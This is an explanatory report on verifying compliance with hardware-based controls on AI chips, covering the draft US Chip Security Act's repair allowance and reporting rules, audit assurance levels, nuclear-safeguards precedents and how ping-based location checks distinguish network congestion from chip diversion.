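# Verifying compliance with hardware controls and tracking rules for AI chips

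## What is being verified, and why missing evidence is ambiguous

Hardware controls on AI chips let an outsider confirm that someone is following a rule. They can be features of a chip, its firmware or its server, or physical checks on the chip. Governments and researchers have proposed them for export restrictions, domestic regulation and possible AI treaties. Many of these controls are new or do not exist yet, so for some years some chips will lack them and others will have controls that fail.

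An operator (the company or state that holds and runs the chips) might tell a visiting inspector that 300 of the 10,000 chips in one data centre cannot yet report their location. The 300 may come from an older batch, or a firmware update may have gone wrong. The operator may also have shipped them to a buyer abroad and filled the racks with empty casings. It would tell the inspector the same thing in every case. The oversight body (whoever must judge compliance: a regulator, a treaty inspectorate, or a company checking its customers) must work out whether this is an honest delay or evasion. In an honest delay, the control is missing, late or broken for reasons the operator did not contrive, and the operator still keeps to the rule's purpose. Evasion means keeping a control absent, disabling it or feeding it false information in order to do something the control would reveal.

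*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that make one party more confident that another is following the rules. It makes sense to define them in terms of confidence because few of the available checks amount to proof.

### Why the rules attach to chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues for regulating AI through chips because AI systems become more capable as developers use more computing power to train them, and that power comes from physical objects that inspectors can identify, count and track. Only one operator can hold a given chip at a time, whereas datasets and algorithms are easy to copy. Chip production is also highly concentrated. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, one company, TSMC,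 manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares chips with the other things a developer needs by how specialised each is to large-scale AI and how much physical space it takes up. Chips are specialised and take up a lot of space. Algorithms are also specialised but leave almost no physical trace. Electricity is hard to hide but has many other uses. An inspector who monitors chips can therefore see a good deal of AI work while seeing relatively little unrelated business.

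Counting chips shows how much computing an operator could do, but most rules require more than that. A control may have to establish a chip's identity (that it is the registered device and not a substitute), its location, its user, how much computing it has done, or what kind of work it did. Some methods for establishing these are much closer to ready than others. For location, Scher and Thiergart describe visits by inspectors, which could begin immediately, and remote reports from the chip, which depend on a secret key inside it. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

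*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorted 20 proposed mechanisms by readiness. Cloud companies' billing records already show how many chip-hours a customer has used, though each company's records cover only its own services. Identity checks on cloud customers are close to ready. Counting operations on the chip itself, in a way its owner cannot falsify, still needs research. Software that reads signals such as power draw and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody has tested it systematically against an operator who disguises the workload.

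How much the 300 chips matter depends on the rule. If the rule caps the computing power an operator may own, Baker and colleagues point out that the oversight body only has to check that there are no large undeclared clusters. An inspector who can physically locate all 300 chips can add them to the operator's total. If an export licence confines the chips to one country, compliance depends entirely on where they are. If the rule governs how developers train their models, even accurate location reports from all 10,000 chips would provide little evidence about compliance.

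### Four claims an operator can make

An operator will usually explain a gap in the evidence by saying that the chip never had the control, that the control is broken, that the control works but gives only weaker evidence, or that the rule does not apply to this chip.

**The chip never had the control.** This is true of any chip that left the factory or the country before the requirement began. The manufacturer's records can confirm the model and the date. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies a proposed security processor that would sit alongside each AI chip. Aarne and Petrie expect a census of older chips to reach very high coverage fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies hold the vast majority of them. They also warn that a government might press companies to falsify the records. Age is an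 innocent explanation for a missing control, but it doesn't explain why an operator has been buying up older chips since the rule came in, or why it turns down a retrofit (adding a control to hardware already in place) once a working one is on offer. Aarne and Petrie list stockpiling legal chips without controls as one way to get around a hardware regime.

**The control is broken.** If this explanation is true, there is a device to examine, a fault that a technician can reproduce, and perhaps a repair ticket filed before the inspector asked. It is a cover story if somebody disabled the control or if the "failed" chip has left the building. Aarne and Petrie suggest two requirements that would make the cover story harder to maintain. Operators would dispose of dead devices verifiably, for instance by sending them to a trusted facility for destruction. Chips would also log every period without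 power, and operators would have to account for each one, because somebody could tamper with a chip while it is off.

**The control gives only weaker evidence for now.** Often nothing stronger exists. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives the example of retrofitting tamper-detecting power meters and bandwidth monitors, which can record a chip's energy use and communications but nothing about the computation inside. An operator's claim that no stronger evidence is available becomes suspect when the evidence offered doesn't cover what the rule forbids. Ansari notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, so they are little evidence of compliance with a rule on training runs. A fair test is whether the operator will accept other checks in place of the missing technology. Scher and Thiergart argue that access, such as physical inspection of a data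 centre, can often substitute for methods that are not ready. An honest operator may still refuse some kinds of access to protect trade secrets, but refusing every kind is much harder to justify.

**The rule does not apply to this chip.** Any regime has to define which chips it covers. US export controls do this by performance, and Aarne and Petrie think an international regime could probably exempt consumer graphics cards, although the best gaming cards are not dramatically weaker for AI than data-centre chips. A specification sheet is enough to establish whether a single chip is exempt. But an operator can abuse the rules by pooling thousands of exempt chips into one cluster, or by splitting its work among several cloud providers so that none of them sees a reportable amount. To test a claim of exemption, the oversight body therefore has to check how the chips are connected and what else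 the operator holds or rents.

### Assurance

Assurance is how far an oversight body can trust a piece of evidence if the operator is trying to deceive it. A company's written statement that all its chips are where they should be may be accurate and still carry almost no assurance, because a company that was lying would write the same thing. AI regulation has so far relied on this kind of evidence. Ansari reviewed the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had set up an independent technical check on the training figures that developers report.

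*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. The scale was designed for a company's safety and security as a whole, including its chips, but it is useful here too.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks of testing one system, plus the company's own statements | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any intentional concealment |
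| 2, moderate | Months of direct evidence, internal records, staff interviews | Negligence; practice that departs from policy in the areas examined | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Years of continuous monitoring, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Compromised monitoring equipment or chip supply; collusion among several parties |
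| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, signed reports from hardware, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The important difference is between levels 2 and 3. Brundage and colleagues write that auditors at the two lower levels may catch errors but are less likely to catch fraud. An auditor at level 1 would take the story about the 300 chips largely on trust. At level 2, the auditor would sample repair records and interview the technicians, and so would catch a careless operator more readily than a dishonest one. Level 4 includes surprise visits and the destruction of sample chips to look for tampering. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible and guessed that either could cost several million dollars a year. For now, an oversight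 body will often have to decide on evidence that could not have ruled out a determined liar.

### What silence is worth

Weak evidence can still shift a judgement, and the likelihood ratio measures by how much. It is the number of times more probable a piece of evidence is if the operator is evading than if the operator is honest and merely late or unlucky. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of every 100 illegally moved chips stop reporting their location, while the other 20 send a false one:

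- Honest chips are often silent, 40 in every 100: 80 ÷ 40 = 2.
- Honest chips are rarely silent, 2 in every 100: 80 ÷ 2 = 40.

The inspector multiplies the ratio by the odds held beforehand. Suppose the inspector starts with a 5% suspicion that somebody has moved a particular chip, which is odds of 1 to 19. If honest chips often go silent, the chip's silence raises the odds to 2 to 19 and the suspicion to about 10%. If honest chips rarely go silent, the same silence raises the odds to 40 to 19 and the suspicion to about 68%.

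Aarne and Petrie apply the same reasoning to chips that disappear. A state could let some of its chips "go missing" and move them to a secret data centre, but it can plausibly deny this only if chips genuinely go missing at an appreciable rate. The lower that rate, the less plausible the denial. This is a strong reason to record dead chips and power cuts even when nobody suspects anything, since good records of genuine failures make an unexplained one easier to notice.

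New controls fail often, and at first nobody knows the rate. Ansari found a similar gap for power monitoring, where no published study reports how often it would mistake other work for AI training. Until somebody measures how often a control fails without tampering, the oversight body has to guess the number it divides by when weighing missing evidence. If 300 chips go silent at once, the assessment also depends on whether a single fault could have silenced them all.

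### Late, non-compliant or evasive

Even with a good estimate of the odds, the oversight body still has to decide what to conclude about the operator. It can find that the operator is late, has broken the rule, or has deliberately evaded it, and each finding needs different proof.

Establishing lateness requires the least information, only the deadline and the condition of the control on that day. Whether lateness is also a breach depends on how the rule treats repairs, and US chip-tracking legislation makes some allowance for them.

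Non-compliance means that the operator had a duty and did not meet it, whatever the motive. Nuclear inspection has the longest experience of making this finding on incomplete evidence. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, explains that the negotiators of the standard inspection agreement thought the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was unlikely ever to prove that a state had turned nuclear material to weapons, so they let the agency's board act when inspectors are "not able to verify" that the state has not done so. In Carlson's account, the board still needs enough evidence to make weapons use more likely than not, and it must give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the board. A state that refuses to cooperate can be found non-compliant on that ground alone, and Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could also define refusal as a procedural violation.

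When a state fails to declare nuclear material, the starting presumption is that the omission may be part of a weapons effort, and the state has to show otherwise. The board reviewed such failures by South Korea in 2004 and Egypt in 2005–8. It considered the breaches very serious but did not find non-compliance, a term that Carlson reserves for material breaches and that therefore sets a higher bar than an ordinary regulator's finding. Both countries had poor training, a regulator without enough independence and a weak safeguards culture. An operator with 300 unexplained chips could similarly be clearly at fault without having done what the inspector fears.

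US export law distinguishes sharply between evasion, which requires proof of intent, and ordinary breach. Under the U.S. Code, a violation is a crime only if it is wilful, and the penalty can reach 20 years in prison. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, can impose administrative penalties without proving wilfulness. BIS's *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases* acknowledges that many apparent violations come from good-faith misreadings or carelessness, and BIS often responds to these with a warning letter or no action. It treats a case as more serious if managers knew about the conduct, someone hid it from regulators, or the firm found a significant violation and chose not to disclose it. A pattern of violations also counts against a firm, but BIS makes allowance when a single inadvertent error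 caused many of them. Three hundred chips with the same faulty firmware would look like such a case.

An oversight body can act before it establishes intent. Baker and colleagues set out steps for responding to ambiguous findings, beginning with a request for clarification and a closer inspection of the suspicious part of the site. In extreme cases, inspectors could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its clusters while they investigate. That would stop a violation on the declared chips, but it would seriously disrupt an honest operator's work and would not affect chips already removed from the building.

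## The Chip Security Act and its allowance for repair time

The Chip Security Act is a bill in the US Congress that would make companies keep checking the location of advanced AI chips sold abroad. The 2026 versions allow a "reasonable time" to verify or repair a failed check before anyone has to report it to BIS, which is part of the Commerce Department. The department would decide how long that time is. The bill therefore comes close to writing into law the delay an honest company may need to fix a failed check. As of 9 December 2026, Congress had not passed the bill.

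### The bill's route through Congress

Bill Huizenga, a Republican representative from Michigan, introduced the bill in May 2025 with seven cosponsors, including Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. The first text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act*, gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. It did not list acceptable methods or make any allowance for repairs.

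Later drafts were looser. By July 2025, a substitute text on file at the U.S. House of Representatives accepted on-site audits as a mechanism. At the end of August, Huizenga drafted the bill as an amendment to that year's defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*). Legislators often try to attach other measures to the annual defence bill because Congress almost always passes it, but the Chip Security Act was not included that year. Nvidia, the AI chip designer, was lobbying with White House support to strip a similar measure from the same package, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

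On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 to approve a rewritten version of the Chip Security Act (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over alleged diversion (moving a chip, or access to it, to a place or user its licence does not allow). Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the indictment had given the bill new urgency.

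Huizenga offered a further revision on 28 June, this time as an amendment to the 2027 defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). In mid-July, *Tech* (2026), a news report on Senator Jim Banks's website, said the Senate's version of the bill would include the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signed off on all three in early December, just before leading a hearing at which lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive about smuggling.

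A senior House Republican released the final text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that it included new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote that week. On 9 December The Business Times expected Congress to pass it within days. The tracking clauses may have changed again since June. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the final bill softened a companion measure on chipmaking equipment.

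The table compares the first bill and the June amendment with the March committee text, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*.

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control due | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
| What a chip needs before export or transfer | Built-in location verification | An approved mechanism, "to the maximum extent practicable" | An approved mechanism, as far as Commerce's own report recommends |
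| What triggers a report to BIS | Credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | A mechanism's failure to confirm that a chip was not diverted | As in March |
| Status of the reporting duty | Mandatory | The final rule "includes" it | The final rule "may include" it |
| Time to verify or repair first | None | "Reasonable time" | "Reasonable time" |
| Enhanced controls | Mandatory if Commerce finds them appropriate, within about three years | Optional, within about four years | Optional, within about four years |

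All three versions limit the basic requirement to techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law. This protects companies from impossible orders, but also makes it harder to claim later that the technology did not exist. Because Commerce could demand only what was already feasible, an operator making that claim would be disputing Commerce's judgement and would need evidence about its own chips.

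The June wording also limits the requirement to what Commerce recommends. Commerce would have 210 days after enactment to recommend mechanisms to Congress, and cautious recommendations would produce a weak rule.

### The checks that would count

Under the June amendment, Commerce could choose among several kinds of checks and require different ones for different regions or companies, depending on the risk of diversion.

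The simplest check is an on-site audit or inventory, in which someone counts the chips at the customer's approved address. This requires no new technology and works for chips of any age. The draft requires only that audits be "periodic" and does not specify who carries them out, so an inventory by the operator's own staff might qualify unless Commerce's regulations exclude it.

Commerce could also accept a company's declaration that every chip is accounted for. The bill calls these declarations "attestations", a word engineers also use for signed reports from a device. The declaration could come from an American company, its subsidiary or another firm that the Secretary considers reliable. An American company would have to certify, in a way that Commerce could verify, that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips until their disposal. A US cloud company running its own data centre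 in Malaysia could probably do this, but a company that sells servers to a Malaysian firm probably could not.

These conditions give the declaration more assurance than an ordinary written statement, but they have gaps. The certificate covers only repairs that the American company does or directly supervises, so it is unclear how the draft treats a chip sent to an outside repair shop. The conditions also refer only to American companies and their subsidiaries. For a foreign firm, the draft's only explicit test is the Secretary's finding that the firm is reliable.

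Ping-based location verification is the most technical option on the list. A trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the signed reply to calculate the chip's maximum possible distance. Under the draft, this would work through software or firmware.

Finally, Commerce could approve any other mechanism, or a combination of mechanisms, that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. A destination of concern is a country under a US arms embargo or any other country the Secretary names.

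A single allowance for "repair" fits failed pings much better than failed audits. A failed ping shows up as a late or missing reply, perhaps within hours of something going wrong, and the cause may well be a software fault. In an audit, an auditor might count 9,700 chips where there should be 10,000, possibly months after the other 300 left. There is little to repair in that case, and the operator has to find the chips or explain where they went.

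### What happens when a check fails

The May 2025 bill required exporters to report promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. They would not have had to report a chip that merely stopped responding. This gave exporters a reason not to investigate, because a company that never did would seldom have had credible information to report.

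The committee reversed this in March 2026. The version Rehman quotes requires a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has *not* gone illegally to a destination of concern. The 300 silent chips from the earlier example would be reportable whatever the reason for their silence. But the rule must also take into account "reasonable time for persons to verify or repair" the mechanism.

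The allowance can make reports more informative because it gives technicians time to fix faulty chips, while smuggled chips stay missing. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 chips in a data centre stop responding. Thirty have been smuggled out of the country, and the other 270 have ordinary faults, 90% of which technicians fix within 30 days.

- On the first day, 30 of the 300 silent chips are diverted, or 10%.
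- After 30 days, 27 faulty chips are still silent alongside the 30 diverted ones, so 30 of 57 are diverted, or about 53%.

BIS would receive 57 reports instead of 300, and more than half would concern a missing chip, but the smuggler would have a month's head start. Once technicians have fixed most of the faults they can fix, extending the repair period gives the smuggler more time without making the reports much more informative.

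Much therefore depends on details that the draft leaves to Commerce. The draft allows reasonable time to repair "the chip security mechanism, identified in the final rule". If "identified" refers to the time, the rule has to state a period, but if it refers to the mechanism, the period could stay vague. The draft also leaves open whether the repair period starts when the check fails or when somebody notices the failure, and whether a chip that responds once a month gets a new repair period each time.

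It is also unclear who would have to report. The June amendment has Commerce seek public comment on which categories of people the requirement should cover. A chip designer running the location server might see a missed ping immediately but not know what was happening in the building. The data centre's operator could check the rack, but would have the strongest motive to report a missing chip as broken.

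The draft is more seriously ambiguous about tampering. It lists evidence of tampering among the failures to report, in the same sentence as the repair allowance, and does not clearly exclude it from that allowance. An operator who found a broken seal might claim time to "verify" it before telling anyone. The first bill required exporters to report credible information of tampering promptly, and Commerce could restore that rule in its regulations. Commerce could also require operators to preserve the faulty device and its logs. The June text does not require this, so during an apparently ordinary repair, a technician could wipe or discard the best evidence of what happened.

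The 2026 drafts also cover fewer kinds of diversion than the first bill did. The 2025 bill would have required an exporter to report a chip that had gone to any location or user not listed on the licence application. The newer drafts cover only chips that have gone illegally to a destination of concern. If a licensed data centre in one Southeast Asian country sold its chips without permission to a buyer in another, the exporter might not have to report it unless the chips moved on to an embargoed country, though the sale could still be illegal under existing export law. A Chinese company could also rent the chips over the internet without moving them. According to Shepardson and Freifeld, the December defence bill deals with such rentals separately by requiring a licence for remote access.

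In June, Huizenga's amendment made the whole reporting duty optional by changing a rule that "includes" it to one that "may include" it. Commerce could comply with that version by issuing a rule that didn't require anyone to report a failed check. The Secretary could still verify who owns an exported chip and where it is, keep a record of every such chip, and demand information for that record from anyone involved in designing, selling, guarding or exporting the chips. But these powers are optional too, and without reports of failed checks BIS would know less about where to use them.

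If Commerce adopts the reporting duty, breaking it would violate the Export Control Reform Act, the main US export-control statute. A company that reported a failed check on time would have met the duty even if the repair took a long time, although BIS could still ask whether a working mechanism covered the chip. A company that failed to report within the allowed time would be in breach even if all its chips were still in their racks, but the breach would be criminal only if the failure was wilful.

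### Chips that may lawfully lack a control

Many operators could lawfully have chips with no control. The June amendment's requirements apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so they would not cover chips that stay inside the United States. An older chip already in a foreign data centre would not need a retrofit as long as it stayed there with the same user. BIS would therefore need the date of a chip's last transfer as well as its date of manufacture to test an operator's claim that the chip predates the rule.

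BIS could still ask where an older chip is, because the Secretary's power to verify location extends to any covered product that someone "has exported", and the text contains no cut-off date. The operator could lawfully have no device that reports the chip's location automatically, but that would not entitle it to refuse to answer.

The draft exempts central processing units, chips that mainly route network traffic, and chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres. Because the last exemption depends on what a chip was made and sold for, a warehouse full of gaming cards wired together for AI work would apparently remain exempt. Companies that only manufacture chips to other firms' designs would also have no duties.

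Under another clause, nothing in the bill directs Commerce to mandate kill switches, geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a set area), or location verification that requires physical changes to a chip. This is a rule for interpreting the bill, and Commerce keeps its other enforcement powers under export law, so the clause may not amount to an outright ban. It still has a considerable practical effect, because an operator could fairly answer a demand for pings by showing that its chips would need new hardware to support them. That argument would not work against a demand for an audit, since an auditor needs only to find the chip and read its serial number.

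Requirements could vary by region and by company, so one operator might have to submit an annual declaration while another with identical chips has to provide a daily ping. An inspector would have to establish which requirement applied to an operator before checking whether the operator had met it.

The government could also waive any of the requirements. The Secretary would have to find that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that existing export powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips free of such requirements. The Secretary would also have to send Congress a detailed quantitative justification at least 30 days in advance. A waiver would depend on the state of the market, so a broken device would not qualify an individual operator for one.

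### The four-year wait

Basic mechanisms would be due one year after enactment. Commerce would then have until the end of the second year to assess whether stronger ones were worth requiring, and up to two more years to require them. If the president signed the bill in December 2026, the latest dates would be as follows.

| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Commerce recommends basic mechanisms to Congress | July 2027 |
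| Commerce proposes regulations | September 2027 |
| Final rule and basic requirement | December 2027 |
| First assessment of enhanced mechanisms | December 2028 |
| Enhanced mechanisms required, if Commerce chooses | December 2030 |

The 2025 bill would have reached the last step within three years and required Commerce to act on any mechanism it found appropriate. Under the June text, the process could take longer than four years, because Commerce would repeat its assessment annually for three more years, until 2031. On a natural reading, an improvement that Commerce first identified in the final round might not become mandatory until 2033.

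These time limits are maximums, as Rehman points out, and Commerce could move faster. If Commerce used all the time available, BIS would have little basis for objecting to weak evidence. Until December 2027, an exporter could ship chips with no tracking mechanism if the sale was otherwise legal. For up to three years after that, an operator might rely on a periodic inventory, with no remote location check and no protection against tampering. BIS might consider this poor evidence but have no violation to charge. Throughout the period, it could still investigate smuggling under existing law.

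The deadlines also give buyers a reason to buy early. A chip that reached its foreign user in November 2030 would not need an enhanced mechanism unless someone later transferred it. A surge of orders just before a deadline would be legal but hard to interpret, because companies short of computing power would also be placing large orders.

Even the enhanced mechanisms might reveal only where a chip is. The first bill directed Commerce to study ways to check what a chip is computing (workload verification) and ways to alter how illegally acquired chips work. The June amendment mentions neither, though Commerce could still study both under a general clause about preventing unauthorised use.

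### The arguments over feasibility and speed

Supporters argue that the United States cannot safely sell advanced chips abroad without knowing where they go. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that exporters need confidence that chips will not end up with the Chinese military. FDD Action, an advocacy group that lobbied for the bill, called it critical to national security in its *Action Alert* (2026).

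The 2025 bill included a statement that better tracking could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to more countries. The June amendment keeps that possibility open by having Commerce recommend where it could relax export controls for chips with approved mechanisms. Relaxing them would give honest operators a commercial reason to install the mechanisms early.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster later told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia representatives had responded to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", but had never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to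 the magazine's request for comment.

Foster is a cosponsor recalling private conversations, so his account is modest evidence about Nvidia and little evidence about other chip designers. The two statements are also compatible, since a company can be confident that it can build a system that nobody has yet tested across a whole industry's exports. But the association's objection is weaker against the 2026 drafts than against the first bill. Pings could plausibly be infeasible, but audits and inventories are ordinary business practice, and a company that could not yet implement pings could be asked to do those instead.

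A chip that answers outside signals gives attackers another channel to try, and a feature that can disable a smuggled chip might also disable a legitimate customer's. To address such concerns, the first bill required Commerce to study whether new mechanisms would introduce vulnerabilities. The June amendment keeps that study, adds that nothing in the bill directs Commerce to require a mechanism that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, and requires Commerce to prioritize reducing security risks when developing enhanced mechanisms. An operator who refused a firmware update on security grounds would therefore have a reasonable argument, and BIS could offer an audit instead of the update.

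Rehman, by contrast, objects that the bill is too slow and too lenient. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines but gives no direct evidence. Rehman's comparison of the deadlines is accurate, however, and Rehman correctly observes that "periodic" inspections can be announced in advance. An operator with advance notice could remove incriminating equipment, or borrow chips to fill empty racks, before the auditors arrived. Rehman also wants the register of chips and their users to be compulsory, partly because inspectors could later use it to verify a treaty.

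The June wording would let Commerce order surprise audits, since "periodic" does not rule them out and the Secretary may verify locations in any manner that seems appropriate. It is less certain that BIS could afford to run many of them. *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office's estimate for the March version, put the spending needed at $12 million from 2026 to 2031, or about $2 million a year. On that budget, BIS would probably have to leave most of the counting to chip companies, their customers or auditors they paid.

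## Ping-based location checks and what a slow or missing reply shows

Ping-based location verification could spare an oversight body much of the work of counting chips in person, because a server can check thousands of chips a day remotely. A quick reply to a ping proves that the chip is near the server. A slow reply could mean that the chip has been smuggled, or that it is in the right rack but has a bad internet connection.

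### How the check works

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, adapts ping-based location checks to AI chips. Researchers had mostly designed these checks for cloud storage, to catch providers who moved customers' data abroad to save money. Checking a chip requires trusted servers at known locations and a secret key inside the chip.

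1. The server sends the chip a random number that it has never used before, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and returns the signature.
3. The server stops the clock and checks that the signature came from the registered chip.

If the server reused its numbers, an operator could record a reply, ship the chip away and replay the recording from a nearby computer. AI chips generally can't manage the network exchange themselves, so an ordinary processor in the same machine relays the messages. A later proposal with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, therefore requires that this processor be able to forward signatures but not create them.

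Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. In a round trip of *t* milliseconds the signal covers the distance twice, so the chip's distance from the server is at most

200 × *t* ÷ 2 = 100 × *t* kilometres.

Signing also takes time, though probably less than a millisecond, according to the LessWrong post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*. Ignoring this time makes the distance limit slightly too generous, which is the safe direction for an error. Routers, queues and indirect cable routes add further delay, so the chip is usually much closer than the limit.

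IAPS tried the formula on real network timings to a server in Osaka. A signal from Tokyo, about 400 km away, took 4.665 ms each way. This gives a limit of 933 km, which was tight enough to make a location in China implausible. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 ms each way, which gives a limit of 4,848 km. Both Tokyo and Shanghai are within that distance of Osaka, and IAPS would flag a chip with that result for investigation.

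### A chip that should be in Singapore

Suppose an export licence confines a chip to Singapore, and a trusted server there gets a reply in 3 ms. The chip must be within 300 km of the server, which rules out China, since even the island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away. But the chip could still be outside Singapore, because 300 km reaches into Indonesia and about as far as Kuala Lumpur. An operator who had sold the chip to a data centre just over the Malaysian border would pass the check. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) predicts that precision will typically be no better than the country level. In a region of small countries, it can be worse.

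If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 40 ms, the chip is at most 4,000 km away. Southern China is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so the chip could be there, or it could be in Singapore on a congested line. IAPS suggests setting a hard time limit for such cases. A Singapore server checking only that chips are not in China could set the limit at about 19 ms, the shortest possible round trip to Hainan. A 40 ms reply would exceed that limit, but this would mean only that the server could not confirm the chip is outside China.

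A 5 ms reply to a server in Hong Kong would be much stronger evidence against the operator. It would put the chip within 500 km of Hong Kong, whereas a signal from Singapore needs at least 26 ms for the round trip. If the server was honest and nobody had copied the chip's key, the operator's claim that the chip is in Singapore would have to be false.

A careful smuggler could avoid sending a fast, revealing reply to the Hong Kong server by delaying every reply or not answering. Chinese authorities could also interfere with a server in Hong Kong. IAPS cites an experiment in which an attacker who controlled a third of the servers moved a device's apparent location by about 700 km. Pings are therefore good for confirming that honest operators are following the rules, but they will seldom prove that a competent smuggler is breaking them.

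### Telling congestion from distance

Repeated pings can help distinguish temporary congestion from the constant delay caused by distance, such as when a chip is in Shenzhen. The later *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposes that each server send about 20 pings and keep only the fastest reply. If each ping had an independent 50% chance of being delayed by congestion, all 20 would be slow about once in a million series. But delays are not independent, because a line that is busy now will probably still be busy a second later. The paper therefore also proposes repeating the test over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the slow readings persist.

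Repeating the ping does not help if the route itself is slow. IAPS gives the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai as about 356 ms, slightly longer than the one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away. A 356 ms reply shows only that the chip is within 35,600 km of the server, which rules out no location because no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart. Better-placed servers can fix some of these cases, particularly if they connect directly to the operator's internet provider. An inspector can also trace the path the messages take, or ask the provider why it is so long.

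Using several servers helps in a different way, as these invented round-trip times show.

| Where the chip is | Singapore server | Hong Kong server |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, clear line | 3 ms | 36 ms |
| Singapore, congested line adding 37 ms | 40 ms | 73 ms |
| Shenzhen, no tampering | 40 ms | 5 ms |
| Shenzhen, operator delays the Hong Kong reply by 68 ms | 40 ms | 73 ms |

Congestion on the chip's own line slows its replies to both servers by the same amount, so the second row differs clearly from the third. That difference would expose a smuggler who had not thought about timing. But the second and fourth rows are identical, so no calculation on those numbers can tell them apart.

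The honest operator can clear the chip with a single fast reply, perhaps at four in the morning or after changing internet provider, but the operator in Shenzhen can't produce one at any hour without cheating the protocol. An oversight body that sees only slow replies should therefore keep measuring for a while and ask the operator to improve the connection. If the operator leaves a cheap repair undone for months, that is some evidence that the chip isn't where it's supposed to be.

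A slow reply is easier to interpret when compared with the chip's past reply times and those of neighbouring chips. IAPS notes that a sudden change in a chip's usual reply time may mean that somebody has moved it, although a change in the data centre's connections can have the same effect. If all 10,000 chips in a building slow down together, a network change is the more likely cause. If 300 slow down while others on the same switches still reply in 3 ms, congestion outside the building cannot be the cause.

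The LessWrong post proposes comparing each signed reply with a plain ping to the same internet address. Congestion on the way there delays both messages equally, so if the signed reply takes 35 ms longer, the machine at that address may be relaying the challenge to a chip elsewhere. An operator could defeat this check by slowing the plain pings too, so the post suggests also pinging other addresses on the same network, which the operator may not control.

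IAPS considered a stricter version of the test, which assumes signals could travel as fast as light in a vacuum, and guessed from its trials with real timings that chips that had not been diverted might fail more than half the time. Even if every diverted chip failed, the likelihood ratio would then be below 2, meaning a diverted chip would be less than twice as likely to fail as one that had not been diverted. Repeated measurements and closer servers should lower the failure rate for undiverted chips, but an oversight body would have to measure that rate in each region, since a good connection in Frankfurt is little evidence of a good one in Jakarta.

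### Adding delay and removing it

Anyone who controls the building can add delay, which makes a chip look farther away than it is, but they can't make it look nearer. Alpay and Alpay (2026) therefore call round-trip time "one-sided evidence" in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. A large added delay may itself attract attention. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) notes that a delay long enough to place the chip anywhere on Earth would be a red flag.

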